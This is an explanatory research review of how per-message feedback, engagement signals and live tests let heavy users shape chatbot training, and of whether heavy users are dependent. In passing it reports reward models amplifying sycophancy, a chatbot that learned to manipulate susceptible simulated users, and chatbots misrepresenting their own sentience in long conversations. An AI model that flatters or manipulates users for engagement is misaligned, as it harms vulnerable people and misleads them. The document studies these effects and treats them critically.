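Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", such as the rater's identity. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on feedback with hidden context ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average chance of beating the others.

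Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that training ranks replies by their actual win rates, averaged over their opponents. Training raises the score of any reply that wins more often than the model predicts and lowers the score of any that wins less often, until every reply's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must end up in the same order as the actual win rates. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each reply any score.

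Under per-message weighting, the voters in this election are ratings, so a heavy user can cast a hundred ballots. Add a balanced reply to the example, and suppose for simplicity that each group is unanimous. Heavy users prefer validating to balanced to critical, and light users prefer balanced to critical to validating. If heavy users supply a share h of the ratings, the Borda counts are:

- validating: h
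- balanced: 1 − h/2
- critical: (1 − h)/2

The validating reply comes first only if heavy users supply more than two thirds of the ratings. At 100 ratings each, they supply 72% and their favorite wins. At 70 each, they would supply 65%, and the balanced reply would win despite their clear majority. The Borda count thus gives light users some protection, because it rewards replies that almost everyone finds acceptable. Halpern and colleagues note the standard complaint that this favors bland answers over distinctive ones.

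According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), earlier work shows that training follows pairwise majorities when a single person judges each comparison. Chatbots usually write fresh replies for each user, so hardly anyone else judges the same pair. If that result carries over to user feedback, half of the ratings would be enough for heavy users' preferences to prevail.

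Comparisons also don't record how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. This saves the majority a minor annoyance but deprives the minority of information they may need to afford college. Mentioning the grants has a higher average benefit but a lower Borda count, because it wins fewer comparisons.

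The reward model does rank replies by average benefit if the hidden differences between people act like the same random noise on every reply. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee this ranking from comparisons alone, however many it has. The number of ratings a person gives doesn't show how much the answers matter to them, since they may rate often because the answers matter a great deal or because they are bored.

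*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling comparisons doesn't recover a neutral "human preference". The resulting score depends on how the developer sampled the comparisons, and on the model and loss function. Per-message weighting is one of these sampling choices.

In practice, disagreement is common and reward models represent it poorly. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several paid annotators had judged each pair of replies. Annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting cases where the preferences were only slight. Most of the disagreements came from vague prompts or differences in taste, such as how long an answer should be. But reward models scored the two replies in these pairs about as far apart as in pairs where annotators agreed, even when the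 training data included every annotator's vote. A real reward model may therefore treat a 69% preference as much closer to unanimous.

Multiple ratings per person would help diagnose this. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with one comparison each, a population of indifferent people looks the same as one split into two opposed camps. Two comparisons each can reveal the camps, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured. Even the light users in the example leave two ratings, but these help only if the developer can tell which ratings came from the same person.

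### From a small majority to uniform behavior

A reward gap changes the chatbot only through reinforcement learning, in which a penalty limits how far the chatbot drifts. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyze where this process ends up. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the whole procedure.) For two replies, the solution is

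new odds = old odds × e^(gap / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the chatbot starts out giving validating and critical replies equally often. Putting the two gaps from the example into the formula gives the following shares of validating replies after training:

| Penalty strength β | Per-user weighting | Per-message weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 83% |
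| 0.1 | 4% | 99.97% |
| No penalty | 0% | 100% |

Xiao and colleagues used the same three values of β in their experiments. At β = 1, the chatbot reproduces the mix of preferences in the data. With a weaker penalty, it almost always gives the reply the majority prefers, and with no penalty, even a 51% majority means it never gives the other reply. Xiao and colleagues call this loss of minority preferences "preference collapse". In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) saw it in a simple simulation where 60% of people preferred concise explanations. With enough comparisons, the trained model always wrote concise ones.

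The table also shows that per-user weighting doesn't prevent collapse. At β = 0.1, only 4% of the model's replies are validating, although people choose such replies 42% of the time. The weights affect which kind of reply the model favors, but how rare the other kind becomes depends on the optimization. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty can counteract but not remove. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) similarly observes that a model that always gives the reply with the highest Borda count can't express a lack of consensus.

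The result also depends on the starting model. If the chatbot initially gives validating replies only 1% of the time, the +0.80 gap raises them to about 2% at β = 1 but 97% at β = 0.1. A strong penalty therefore preserves the starting model's habits, which don't come from users' votes. Xiao and colleagues found this problem in practice. When they drew random pairs of replies from Llama-2-7B, a small open model, it often gave one reply a far higher probability than the other, perhaps because the two differed in length. In such cases the penalty itself can cause preference collapse toward the replies the model already favored.

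Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a more general rule: under light optimization, a behavior becomes more common in proportion to its covariance with the reward across the starting model's replies. For a behavior that is either present or absent in a reply, such as agreeing with the user, that covariance is p(1 − p) times the average reward gap between replies with and without it, where p is how often the model already does it. The same gap therefore changes a behavior's frequency about 25 times as much if the model shows it half the time as if it shows it 1% of the time. The covariance between volume and preference sets the reward gap, while the covariance between behavior and reward sets how far the chatbot moves.

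If developers keep only the highest-scoring of several replies, as Nie and colleagues do, the size of the majority no longer matters, because this method uses only the order of the scores. If half of a chatbot's replies are validating and the reward model always scores those higher, the highest-scoring of four replies will be validating 94% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction by adding a user's mistaken belief to questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, as predicted. These results did not depend on heavy users. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did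 not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because people like to see their own beliefs confirmed. Users who rate a chatbot are nearly always rating answers to their own prompts.

### When the weights matter little

All of this assumes that the reward model can't tell which type of user it is dealing with. If the conversation reveals the type, the context is no longer hidden. The loss then splits into two parts:

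L = 0.72 × (loss on heavy users) + 0.28 × (loss on light users)

A sufficiently flexible model can reduce each part separately by learning one reward gap for conversations with heavy users and another for conversations with light users. The gaps are then +1.39 and −0.41, the values for 80% and 40%. Replacing 0.72 and 0.28 with any other positive weights doesn't change either gap. Each group gets the replies it tends to choose, but those replies aren't always good for the group. In one experiment, a chatbot learned to manipulate only the 2% of simulated users who were susceptible.

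The clues have to be strong, however. Suppose a clue in the conversation identifies the user's type correctly 80% of the time. Conversations that look like light use will then include 1,520 ratings from light users and 1,000 from misidentified heavy users. The validating reply gets 56% of these ratings, so it still wins in most light users' conversations. The clue would have to be right about 89% of the time for the critical reply to win there. Per-user weighting has the opposite fault. With the 80% clue, the validating reply gets only 47% in conversations that look like heavy use, so the critical reply wins in most heavy users' conversations.

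The subject of a conversation alone is probably too weak a clue to tell heavy users from light ones. In Hicke and Tomlinson's data, programming was only about 1.7 times as common among Copilot's most active users as among its least active, whereas a clue that is right 89% of the time has a ratio of about 8. Vocabulary, earlier turns and stored memories of the user could add much more information, and Meta's reward model for hearts received up to ten earlier turns. A short first message with no history reveals much less. Users' weights should therefore matter most for general habits, such as tone or willingness to disagree, that apply to everyone who asks a similar question, and least for preferences that heavy users have only about their own specialties.

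Even when a conversation reveals something about the user, a real reward model may not fit that user's preferences separately, because it uses the same parameters for everybody. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this sharing can make a simple linear reward model rank a reply lower even though everyone prefers it. Training fits one set of parameters to all the comparisons, so the most frequent kinds of comparison can also change how the model ranks replies in the others. Light users also leave fewer ratings, 1,900 against 5,000 in the example, so the model will tend to learn their preferences later and less accurately.

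## Retention, conversation length and live tests

Implicit feedback, such as continuing a conversation or coming back the next day, gives heavy users more influence even if they never rate a reply. Their conversations supply more training data, and they are more likely to be using the product when a company runs a live test.

### Treating a continued conversation as approval

The best-documented case is from 2023 and involves the Chai app, where people chatted with AI characters that played friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made these characters more engaging. The team first fine-tuned GPT-J, a small model by current standards, on novels and other literature. Then, without training the chatbot further, they used a reward model to pick which of four candidate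 replies each user saw, a method called best-of-N selection.

The reward model learned from labels based on whether users continued the conversation. The simplest version labeled a reply good if the user answered it and bad if it was the last one in the conversation. Each chatbot reply became one row of training data, so a conversation with 500 replies adds 499 good rows and one bad one, while one with ten replies adds nine good rows and one bad one.

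This favors the long conversation in two ways. It has fifty times as many rows as the short one, and 99.8% of its replies count as "good", compared with 90% in the short one. Suppose the long conversation is a romantic role-play with a distinctive tone, and fifty short conversations in a plainer tone supply another 500 rows. A reward model that used only tone would learn that the romantic tone raises the odds of an answer from 9:1 to 499:1, although that user might have kept answering whatever the tone. Best-of-N selection would then favor the romantic tone in everybody's conversations. Chai's reward model had little information for telling users apart, because it received only the last three exchanges or, in later versions, a few hundred words of context.

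Some kinds of message are associated with much longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the logs of people, many of whom had exchanged thousands of messages with chatbots. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was over 50% longer. These are correlations, and people who were already absorbed may have invited such messages. A label based on whether the conversation continues would reward these messages whether or not they caused the longer conversations.

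Very long conversations were rare on Chai, but they contained much of the text. Irvine and colleagues report the lengths of 531,044 conversations from one day in October 2022. Half had ten messages or fewer, 1.2% had more than 500, and 0.1% had more than 5,000. In a typical thousand conversations, the longest therefore had more messages than the shortest 500 combined. Free users could send at most 70 messages a day and would have needed at least 72 days to pass 5,000, so the longest conversations must have come from subscribers or from people who kept returning for months.

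These lengths follow a power law with such a long tail that its theoretical average is infinite, so a few enormous conversations can change the measured average from one test to the next. Irvine and colleagues therefore averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages when they compared chatbots. They describe no such limit on the training rows. A blog post by Chai Research, the company behind the app, says the company "simply" sampled signals across dates and models to build a dataset of 170 million rows, and mentions no cap per conversation or user. The company may have applied one without reporting it. If it didn't, the conversations that were too long to include in the evaluation still had their full weight in training.

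The blog post also shows that such labels are far more plentiful than ratings, which makes them attractive to developers. Chai served 70 million replies a day, and users rated about 1% of them, which gave 700,000 star ratings. The same traffic produced 6 million conversation endings and 14 million requests for a new reply.

### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai tested its reward models in two steps. It first measured conversation length in an A/B test of about twelve hours on new and existing users. A system that beat the previous best then went on to a 30-day retention test with at least 10,000 new users in each group. The reward models increased conversation length by as much as 70% and retention by over 30%, compared with the same chatbot without a reward model. The retention figure is relative, so for every 100 users who would have stayed without a reward model, about 130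 stayed with one.

One of the 30-day tests compared reward models that predicted different things:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is probably real. Chai still used conversation length as a stand-in for retention, because retention takes a month to measure and users may have a worse chatbot in the meantime.

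The choice between the two measures matters for light users. A retention test on new users counts each person once, whether that person later sends five messages or 5,000. A twelve-hour test of conversation length mostly reaches people who use the app often. Because that test came first, a chatbot that suited occasional users could fail it before anyone measured whether those users returned.

Retention can also influence training indirectly, because a company that never trains on it may still choose other signals by how well they predict it. Han and colleagues chose hearts as Meta's reward signal partly because users who gave more of them tended to stay. A share of hearted replies ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, after controlling for how many prompts the user had sent. For thumbs-up ratings,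 the odds were 5% higher.

More recent work has trained on retention directly. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. The researchers trained a model to predict what users would do after each reply, such as agree, complain, report an insight or return within a week. They then combined 26 of these predictions into one score and trained the chatbot to raise it.

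In a three-week A/B test with about 6,700 users in each group, the share of people who returned within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, even though sessions became 19% shorter and total time in conversation didn't change significantly. When comparing how people behaved in the two groups, the team used one session per user and cut it off at 50 messages so that heavy users and long sessions wouldn't dominate the averages.

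In simulated conversations, rewarding only the predicted return produced about half the retention gain of the combined score, as one would expect of such a slow signal. Rewarding only the user's agreement with the chatbot produced 95% of that gain, but the simulated users then wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress, which Zhu, Cahn and colleagues interpret as people disclosing less rather than feeling better. The 95% figure is uncertain because, across 43 comparisons with live results, the team's simulations predicted the direction of the change correctly 65% of the time, which could be chance. They did better where both the predicted and the actual change were statistically significant.

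### Who appears in a live test

The groups in an A/B test are comparable with each other, but they may still differ from the product's users as a whole, because only people who show up during the test can take part. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, worked out the consequences at Microsoft. If a person uses the product on any given day with probability p, the chance of staying away for all k days of a test is (1 − p)^k. The chance of appearing at least once is therefore

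1 − (1 − p)^k

In their example, a website has 200 users. Half visit every day, and the other half have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test would include all 100 heavy users and about 50 light ones, so heavy users would make up about two thirds of the sample but only half of the population.

That bias nearly vanishes within a week, because people who visit every other day soon turn up. It lasts much longer if the light users visit only one day in twenty (p = 0.05). Suppose also that a new version of a chatbot raises heavy users' satisfaction by 4 points and lowers light users' satisfaction by 6, and that the test scores each participant once:

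| Length of test | Heavy users' share of the sample | Measured change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95% | +3.5 |
| 7 days | 77% | +1.7 |
| 28 days | 57% | −0.3 |
| Everyone included | 50% | −1.0 |

A company that ran the test for a week would release a version that makes its average user less satisfied. A longer test helps only because the company counts each user once. If it averaged over days of use or messages instead, heavy users would supply 95% of the data however long the test ran, since each of them is active twenty times as often as a light user.

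*Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (Wang, Huang and Han, 2025) describes a nine-day test at WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform, of a search ranking that favored content people had viewed in the previous week. The test eventually included 333,870 users. For the first four days the new ranking appeared to increase clicks, but as more people joined, the effect fell until it was indistinguishable from zero. Early participants tended to be heavy users, who had more recent viewing history for the ranking to use. A favorable live test can also mislead for other reasons, as OpenAI's did before the April 2025 update that it later withdrew.

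Heavy users can also make a live result look more certain than it is, as they do with pooled ratings. Han and colleagues treated the prompts in Meta's live test as independent, and on that assumption the smaller rise in hearts, 9.7%, was narrowly significant (p = 0.034). It would lose significance if the standard error were only about 8% larger, whereas for the 28% rise the standard error would have to triple. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues estimate that treating sessions as independent would understate the standard error by a factor of roughly √8, or 2.8, for Ash, whose users averaged more than eight sessions each. This is close to the worst case, in which all of a person's sessions are alike.

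### Correcting for the missing users

Wang, Huang and Han correct the bias by weighting each participant by the inverse of their chance of taking part. In the seven-day example, a light user has a 30% chance of appearing, so each one who appears counts 3.3 times, which restores light users to half of the total. WeChat has to estimate these chances from user data such as past activity. It models the time until a user's first visit during the test with survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers developed to study how long patients live.

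Across 600 WeChat experiments, the approach raised the true positive rate (how often the company correctly identified changes that worked) by 28–37% and cut the false positive rate by 17–29%. It can't help at the very start of a test, when some kinds of user have hardly appeared, and Wang, Huang and Han advise against stopping a test then. After WeChat adopted the system, its teams ran their tests for longer.

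Wang, Gupta and colleagues propose a correction that needs no estimate of anyone's chance of appearing. They show that if a product has many people who almost never visit, the bias is roughly proportional to 1/k, so doubling the length of a test only halves it. But a bias that shrinks in a known way can be extrapolated to zero. If h(k) is the result of a k-day test, the corrected estimate is

k × h(k) − (k − 1) × h(k − 1)

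To get h(k − 1), they recalculate the result once for each day, leaving out that day's data, and average the answers. Statisticians call this the jackknife.

Their first simulation shows why the correction works. Users' daily probabilities of visiting are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true average effect per user per day is 1/3. One user in fifteen never visits in 14 days. The test leaves these users out of the average, so it overstates the effect as 1/3 × 15/14, or 0.357. Over 13 days, the expected result is 1/3 × 14/13, or 0.359. The formula gives 14 × 0.357 − 13 × 0.359, which is exactly 1/3 before rounding. In 100 simulated tests, the correction reduced the average bias from 0.022 to −0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. A second simulation added a novelty effect, in which a new feature has more impact on people who have used it less. There, the correction reduced the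 bias from 0.037 to 0.013, leaving about a third of it.

The jackknife assumes that the new version doesn't change how often people visit. When the analyst removes a day, anyone who visited only on that day drops out of the calculation. If the new version leads some of these people to return on another day, they stay in the treatment group while similar people in the control group drop out. The two groups then contain different kinds of people, and the formula counts this difference as heavy-user bias. The assumption is reasonable for a new button in a search engine, but a developer who trains a chatbot to improve retention is trying to change how often people visit. WeChat's weights also rely on the assumption that the new version doesn't affect who takes part.

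In *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), Mahmoudzadeh, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft consider the assumption mild for their own products because visit patterns rarely change during a test. They advise checking this first by comparing the number of active days per user in the two groups. They also compared using all the data from a two-week test with using exactly seven days per user from the first visit. The second method treats early and late arrivals more equally, but it excludes anyone who arrives too late to complete seven days, and its results were considerably noisier. They prefer to use all the data in most cases because the biases they found were small and seldom changed a decision. However, their evidence comes from the Bing search engine and the Edge browser, and changes to a chatbot's personality may divide heavy and light users more sharply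 than changes to a browser.

### When dissatisfied users leave the data

If a company keeps retraining its chatbot on user data, the effects of losing users continue after a test ends. People who leave stop producing data, so later rounds of training use data from a selected group, a problem statisticians call survivorship bias. This selection can begin early. In public chat logs, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno found that people who varied their phrasing more in their first sessions went on to use the chatbot for longer. They interpret this as an effect of early exploration, but the same pattern would appear if curious people were more likely to stay. In either case, later logs contain fewer of the people who began with little variety in their phrasing.

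Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model what happens when a company trains on such data again and again. For each group of users,

next round's users = current users × retention + newcomers

where retention is lower for groups that the model serves worse. Suppose that groups A and B each gain 100 newcomers a month, and that A keeps 90% of its users each month while B keeps 70%. A settles at 1,000 users and B at 333, so B is half of the newcomers but only a quarter of the users. If A's members also send three times as many messages each, B supplies just 10% of the data. The company retrains on this data, and the new model suits A slightly better and B slightly worse. If retention moves to 92% and 60% as a result, B's share of the messages eventually falls to about 6%.

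Groups that start out equal can still become unequal. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, one group wants the model's output to be −1 and the other wants +1. The model minimizes the average squared distance from what people want, so when the groups are the same size it outputs 0 and everyone is equally dissatisfied. But if one group happens to become slightly larger, the output moves toward what that group wants, the group keeps more of its members, and its share of the next dataset grows. With the retention rule the researchers chose, a small imbalance grows by about 10% in each round. They also simulated a classifier that began with two groups of 1,000 users and was equally accurate for both. After 500 rounds, one group had almost no users left.

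Hashimoto and colleagues assume a fixed number of newcomers from each group, which may be too optimistic. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) adds the assumption that new users tend to resemble existing ones, for example because people invite their friends, so a shrinking group also recruits fewer new members. In that model, a balanced population can settle into a stable imbalance even though no one designed the system to treat either group unfairly.

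Chai's researchers planned such a loop, in which they would keep updating both the chatbot and its reward model on the latest conversations. The idea now has advocates well outside companion apps. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that systems which receive a measurable reward after release, such as coding assistants whose suggestions users accept or reject, should never stop learning, because the world changes and a fixed model falls behind. Continual learning would help a chatbot keep up with its current users, but when one group left, the chatbot would also adjust sooner to everyone else.

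The feedback loop can go wrong quickly if the system misinterprets why people leave. In an experiment in *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small model handled shopping requests and learned each night from the reactions of simulated users, some of whom thanked it warmly and left without getting what they wanted. In three of five runs, the system counted one to three of these conversations as successes on the first night. Those runs scored between 0 and 3 on the next day's test and never recovered, while the other two reached 55 and 57 after two weeks. A version given the true outcomes scored 62.

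Chai's continuation label is wrong in the opposite direction, because it marks the last reply as bad even when the user left satisfied. Hashimoto and colleagues' model also assumes that people stay when a system serves them well and leave when it doesn't. That is plausible for speech recognition, their main example. But someone may stop using a chatbot because it solved their problem, or keep using it even though it is harming them. In those cases, retention no longer measures how well the chatbot serves each group.

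### Training for the people a model serves worst

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the worst average loss that could result from reweighting the data within set limits, rather than the ordinary average loss. This protects any large enough group that the model serves badly, even if nobody knows who belongs to it. The developer only has to assume a minimum size for the groups worth protecting, and a smaller minimum allows more extreme reweighting.

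In practice, the developer sets a threshold η, ignores every example whose loss is below it, and minimizes the average of

(loss − η)²

over the rest. If η is 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.4 counts for nothing, one with a loss of 0.7 contributes 0.04, and one with a loss of 1.5 contributes 1. Training therefore concentrates on the model's worst failures. In the classifier simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80% for both groups, while ordinary training usually failed one of them after about 300 rounds.

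Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method with people. They trained simple autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, in varying proportions, and asked 1,000 crowdworkers to retype tweets using these systems. The workers then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. When the team fed these answers into their model of repeated training, the robust method raised retention for the African-American English group from 0.7 to 0.85 and median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, while the other group did slightly worse. No workers actually left, however, and the team simulated the later rounds.

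The method can't distinguish a neglected group from bad data, because both produce high losses. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an adversary could create examples that look like a minority. This weakness matters a great deal for user feedback, because a bored user who clicks at random would have a similar effect. A reward model can't predict random choices, so the method would give them extra weight. The method also doesn't favor light users as such. If a heavy user has unusual tastes that the model predicts badly, that person's thousands of messages would count for even more than under per-message weighting. Like any reweighting, the method does nothing for people who left before the company collected its data.

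## Are the heaviest users the most dependent?

People who worry about heavy users' influence often assume that many heavy users are dependent, so that giving heavy users extra weight also gives dependent people extra weight. Dependence means relying on a chatbot in a way that is hard to control or that displaces other support. A programmer who works with a coding agent all day may not be dependent at all, while someone who sends ten messages every night instead of calling a friend may be quite dependent. The most detailed evidence on how much the two groups overlap comes from two studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in 2025.

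### What heavy voice users talk about

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) searched conversations for affective cues, which are signs of emotional engagement such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. A language model read the conversations so that no person had to. It first checked each one for five broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and dependence. If it found a theme, it looked for narrower, related cues. Across 3 million conversations, this produced about 36 million classifications.

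The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by voice messages on even one day became a "power user" for the rest of the study. The comparison group was a random sample of voice users.

Power users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group did, and some classifiers more than twice as often. But the two groups gave broadly similar answers in a survey of 4,076 people. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of each group did.

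The researchers then studied about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. They ranked these users by how often they triggered each classifier, not by how much they used ChatGPT. For most classifiers, the majority of people triggered them rarely or never. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. The result shows that a minority of heavy users accounts for most of the emotional use, but not that this minority uses ChatGPT the most. Over three months, the rates stayed flat or fell for most people with at least 14 days of use, and rose for a small group.

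Affective cues are also only a rough guide to dependence. A student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT might never trigger a classifier, and someone who has one frank conversation about a bereavement would trigger several.

### A month of daily conversations

The second study measured dependence with questionnaires. Researchers recruited 2,539 people, gave them ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. The results describe only the 981 people (39%) who completed the study.

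Most participants did little more than the required minimum, but a few went far beyond it. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total time, the top tenths socialized less at the end than at the start and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. (The questionnaire for emotional dependence asks about distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, and the one for problematic use asks about compulsive use that interferes with life.)

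In the companion paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted each person's final scores from their daily time, adjusting for their first scores, age, gender and assigned condition. People who spent more time ended up lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03), less social (−0.05) and more emotionally dependent (0.10), and their use was more problematic (0.04). All four results were statistically significant, but the relationship was weak. Total time had a correlation of −0.22 with the change in socializing, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in that change.

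Even the heaviest user in the trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, and participants overall averaged 5.3 minutes. Dependence was low when the researchers first measured it, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. They took that measurement after a week of use, so they missed any change during that week. The trial therefore shows that dependence and time rise together at the low end of both, but it included nobody who talked to a chatbot for hours a day.

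The researchers randomized the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk. The link between time and dependence is therefore a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial.

### Which comes first

Chatbot use could cause dependence, or loneliness could lead people to use chatbots more. A divorce, an illness or a lost job could also leave someone with both more free time and a greater need to talk. Under any of these explanations, dependent people would be among the heaviest tenth of users.

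Phang and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. People who socialized less before the trial went on to use the chatbot slightly more (the correlation was −0.09). Adjusting for participants' initial scores removes part of this problem, but it can't account for changes during the trial, such as a relationship ending in the second week.

Usage data can be misleading, as a comparison of voice and text shows. On the ordinary ChatGPT service, voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. In the trial, where people couldn't choose between voice and text, there was no clear sign that voice made users more emotional. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional engagement tend to choose voice. Similarly, people already inclined toward dependence may choose to talk for longer.

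The assigned voices changed how long people talked. Participants with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users. At equal amounts of use, though, they were less dependent than text users. This is weaker evidence that voice reduces dependence than it seems, because someone who spends eight minutes on the less absorbing text version may have been keener from the start than someone who spends eight minutes with the engaging voice.

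A better test is to assign people an amount of use. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), one group talked to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while another carried on as usual. Attachment to AI rose 33 percentage points more in the first group. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) reports that self-reported dependence did not measurably rise in either group. A follow-up survey of 114 participants a year later found no reliable difference in problematic use between the groups. With only 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the survey could have missed a moderate effect, but five weeks of assigned emotional use evidently didn't leave most people with a lasting problem.

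Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead had people stop using AI assistants. The 625 American participants had used ChatGPT for at least a month and spent at least 15 minutes a day on it, nearly three times the average in the OpenAI and MIT trial. The researchers randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the team checked ChatGPT histories for use on other devices.

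Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group compared with the one-day group (p = 0.028), enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact. Their mood, general well-being and working hours didn't change significantly. Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

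About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of conversation topics. Some said that during the break they had asked relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked the chatbot. Regular, practical use can apparently replace a little human contact, even in people who show no particular sign of dependence.

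The heaviest users did not gain the most from stopping, which is evidence against the idea that the harm from using a chatbot grows with volume. The effect of stopping on loneliness was unrelated to how much time people said they spent on AI each day (β = 0.002), although it was larger for people who had had their accounts longer. However, the daily figures were self-reported, and the study accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent.

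The main result is also fragile. The researchers planned the sample to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, and 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The direction of the effect is plausible, and a randomized design gives much better evidence of cause than the OpenAI and MIT correlations, but the result concerns loneliness rather than dependence.

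Following people for longer doesn't settle the question unless researchers also control how much they use chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots intensively at the follow-up spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. But all three were measured in the same survey, so it's unclear which came first. Intensity in the first survey had no direct association with well-being at the follow-up.

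No study here recorded life events well enough to test the third explanation. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether some users became more emotional over time because of the chatbot or because of events in their lives.

### How much of the data dependent users supply

Copilot's most active users use it for programming and professional writing, which suggests that many heavy users are working. But heavy users also turn to AI for company more often than others do. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults before a trial and found that heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have sought companionship or emotional support from AI. The two findings are compatible, since people who use AI for everything will also use it for company.

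Problematic use seems more closely related to what people use a chatbot for than to how often they use it. In Suh and colleagues' follow-up, problematic use had a correlation of 0.69 with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties, and 0.44 with frequency of use. The first figure is probably inflated, because the questionnaire for problematic use also covers turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness. The second may be too low, because the frequency scale stopped at "multiple times per day" and so put someone who sends five messages a day in the same category as someone who sends 500.

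But among people who talked for longer in the OpenAI and MIT trial, those assigned non-personal topics became more dependent than those who could choose their topics. People told to discuss the history of technology may have wanted something else from the conversation, though, so their assigned topic wasn't necessarily their purpose.

Researchers who study dependence directly also doubt that time is a good measure of it. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants' reported behavior didn't match time-based definitions of AI dependence. Even emotional attachment is an ambiguous sign. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a survey of companion-app users in which frequent use predicted attachment, which was associated with higher well-being but also a less clear sense of self.

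These correlations allow a rough estimate of how much of the data dependent people supply. Suppose again that messages per person follow a lognormal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that dependence follows a bell curve and has a correlation of ρ with the logarithm of use. The share of messages from the most dependent tenth of users is then

share = Φ(ρσ − 1.28)

This is the earlier formula for the heaviest users, except that ρ reduces the effect of uneven use. The table uses the two gaps from OpenAI's workplace data.

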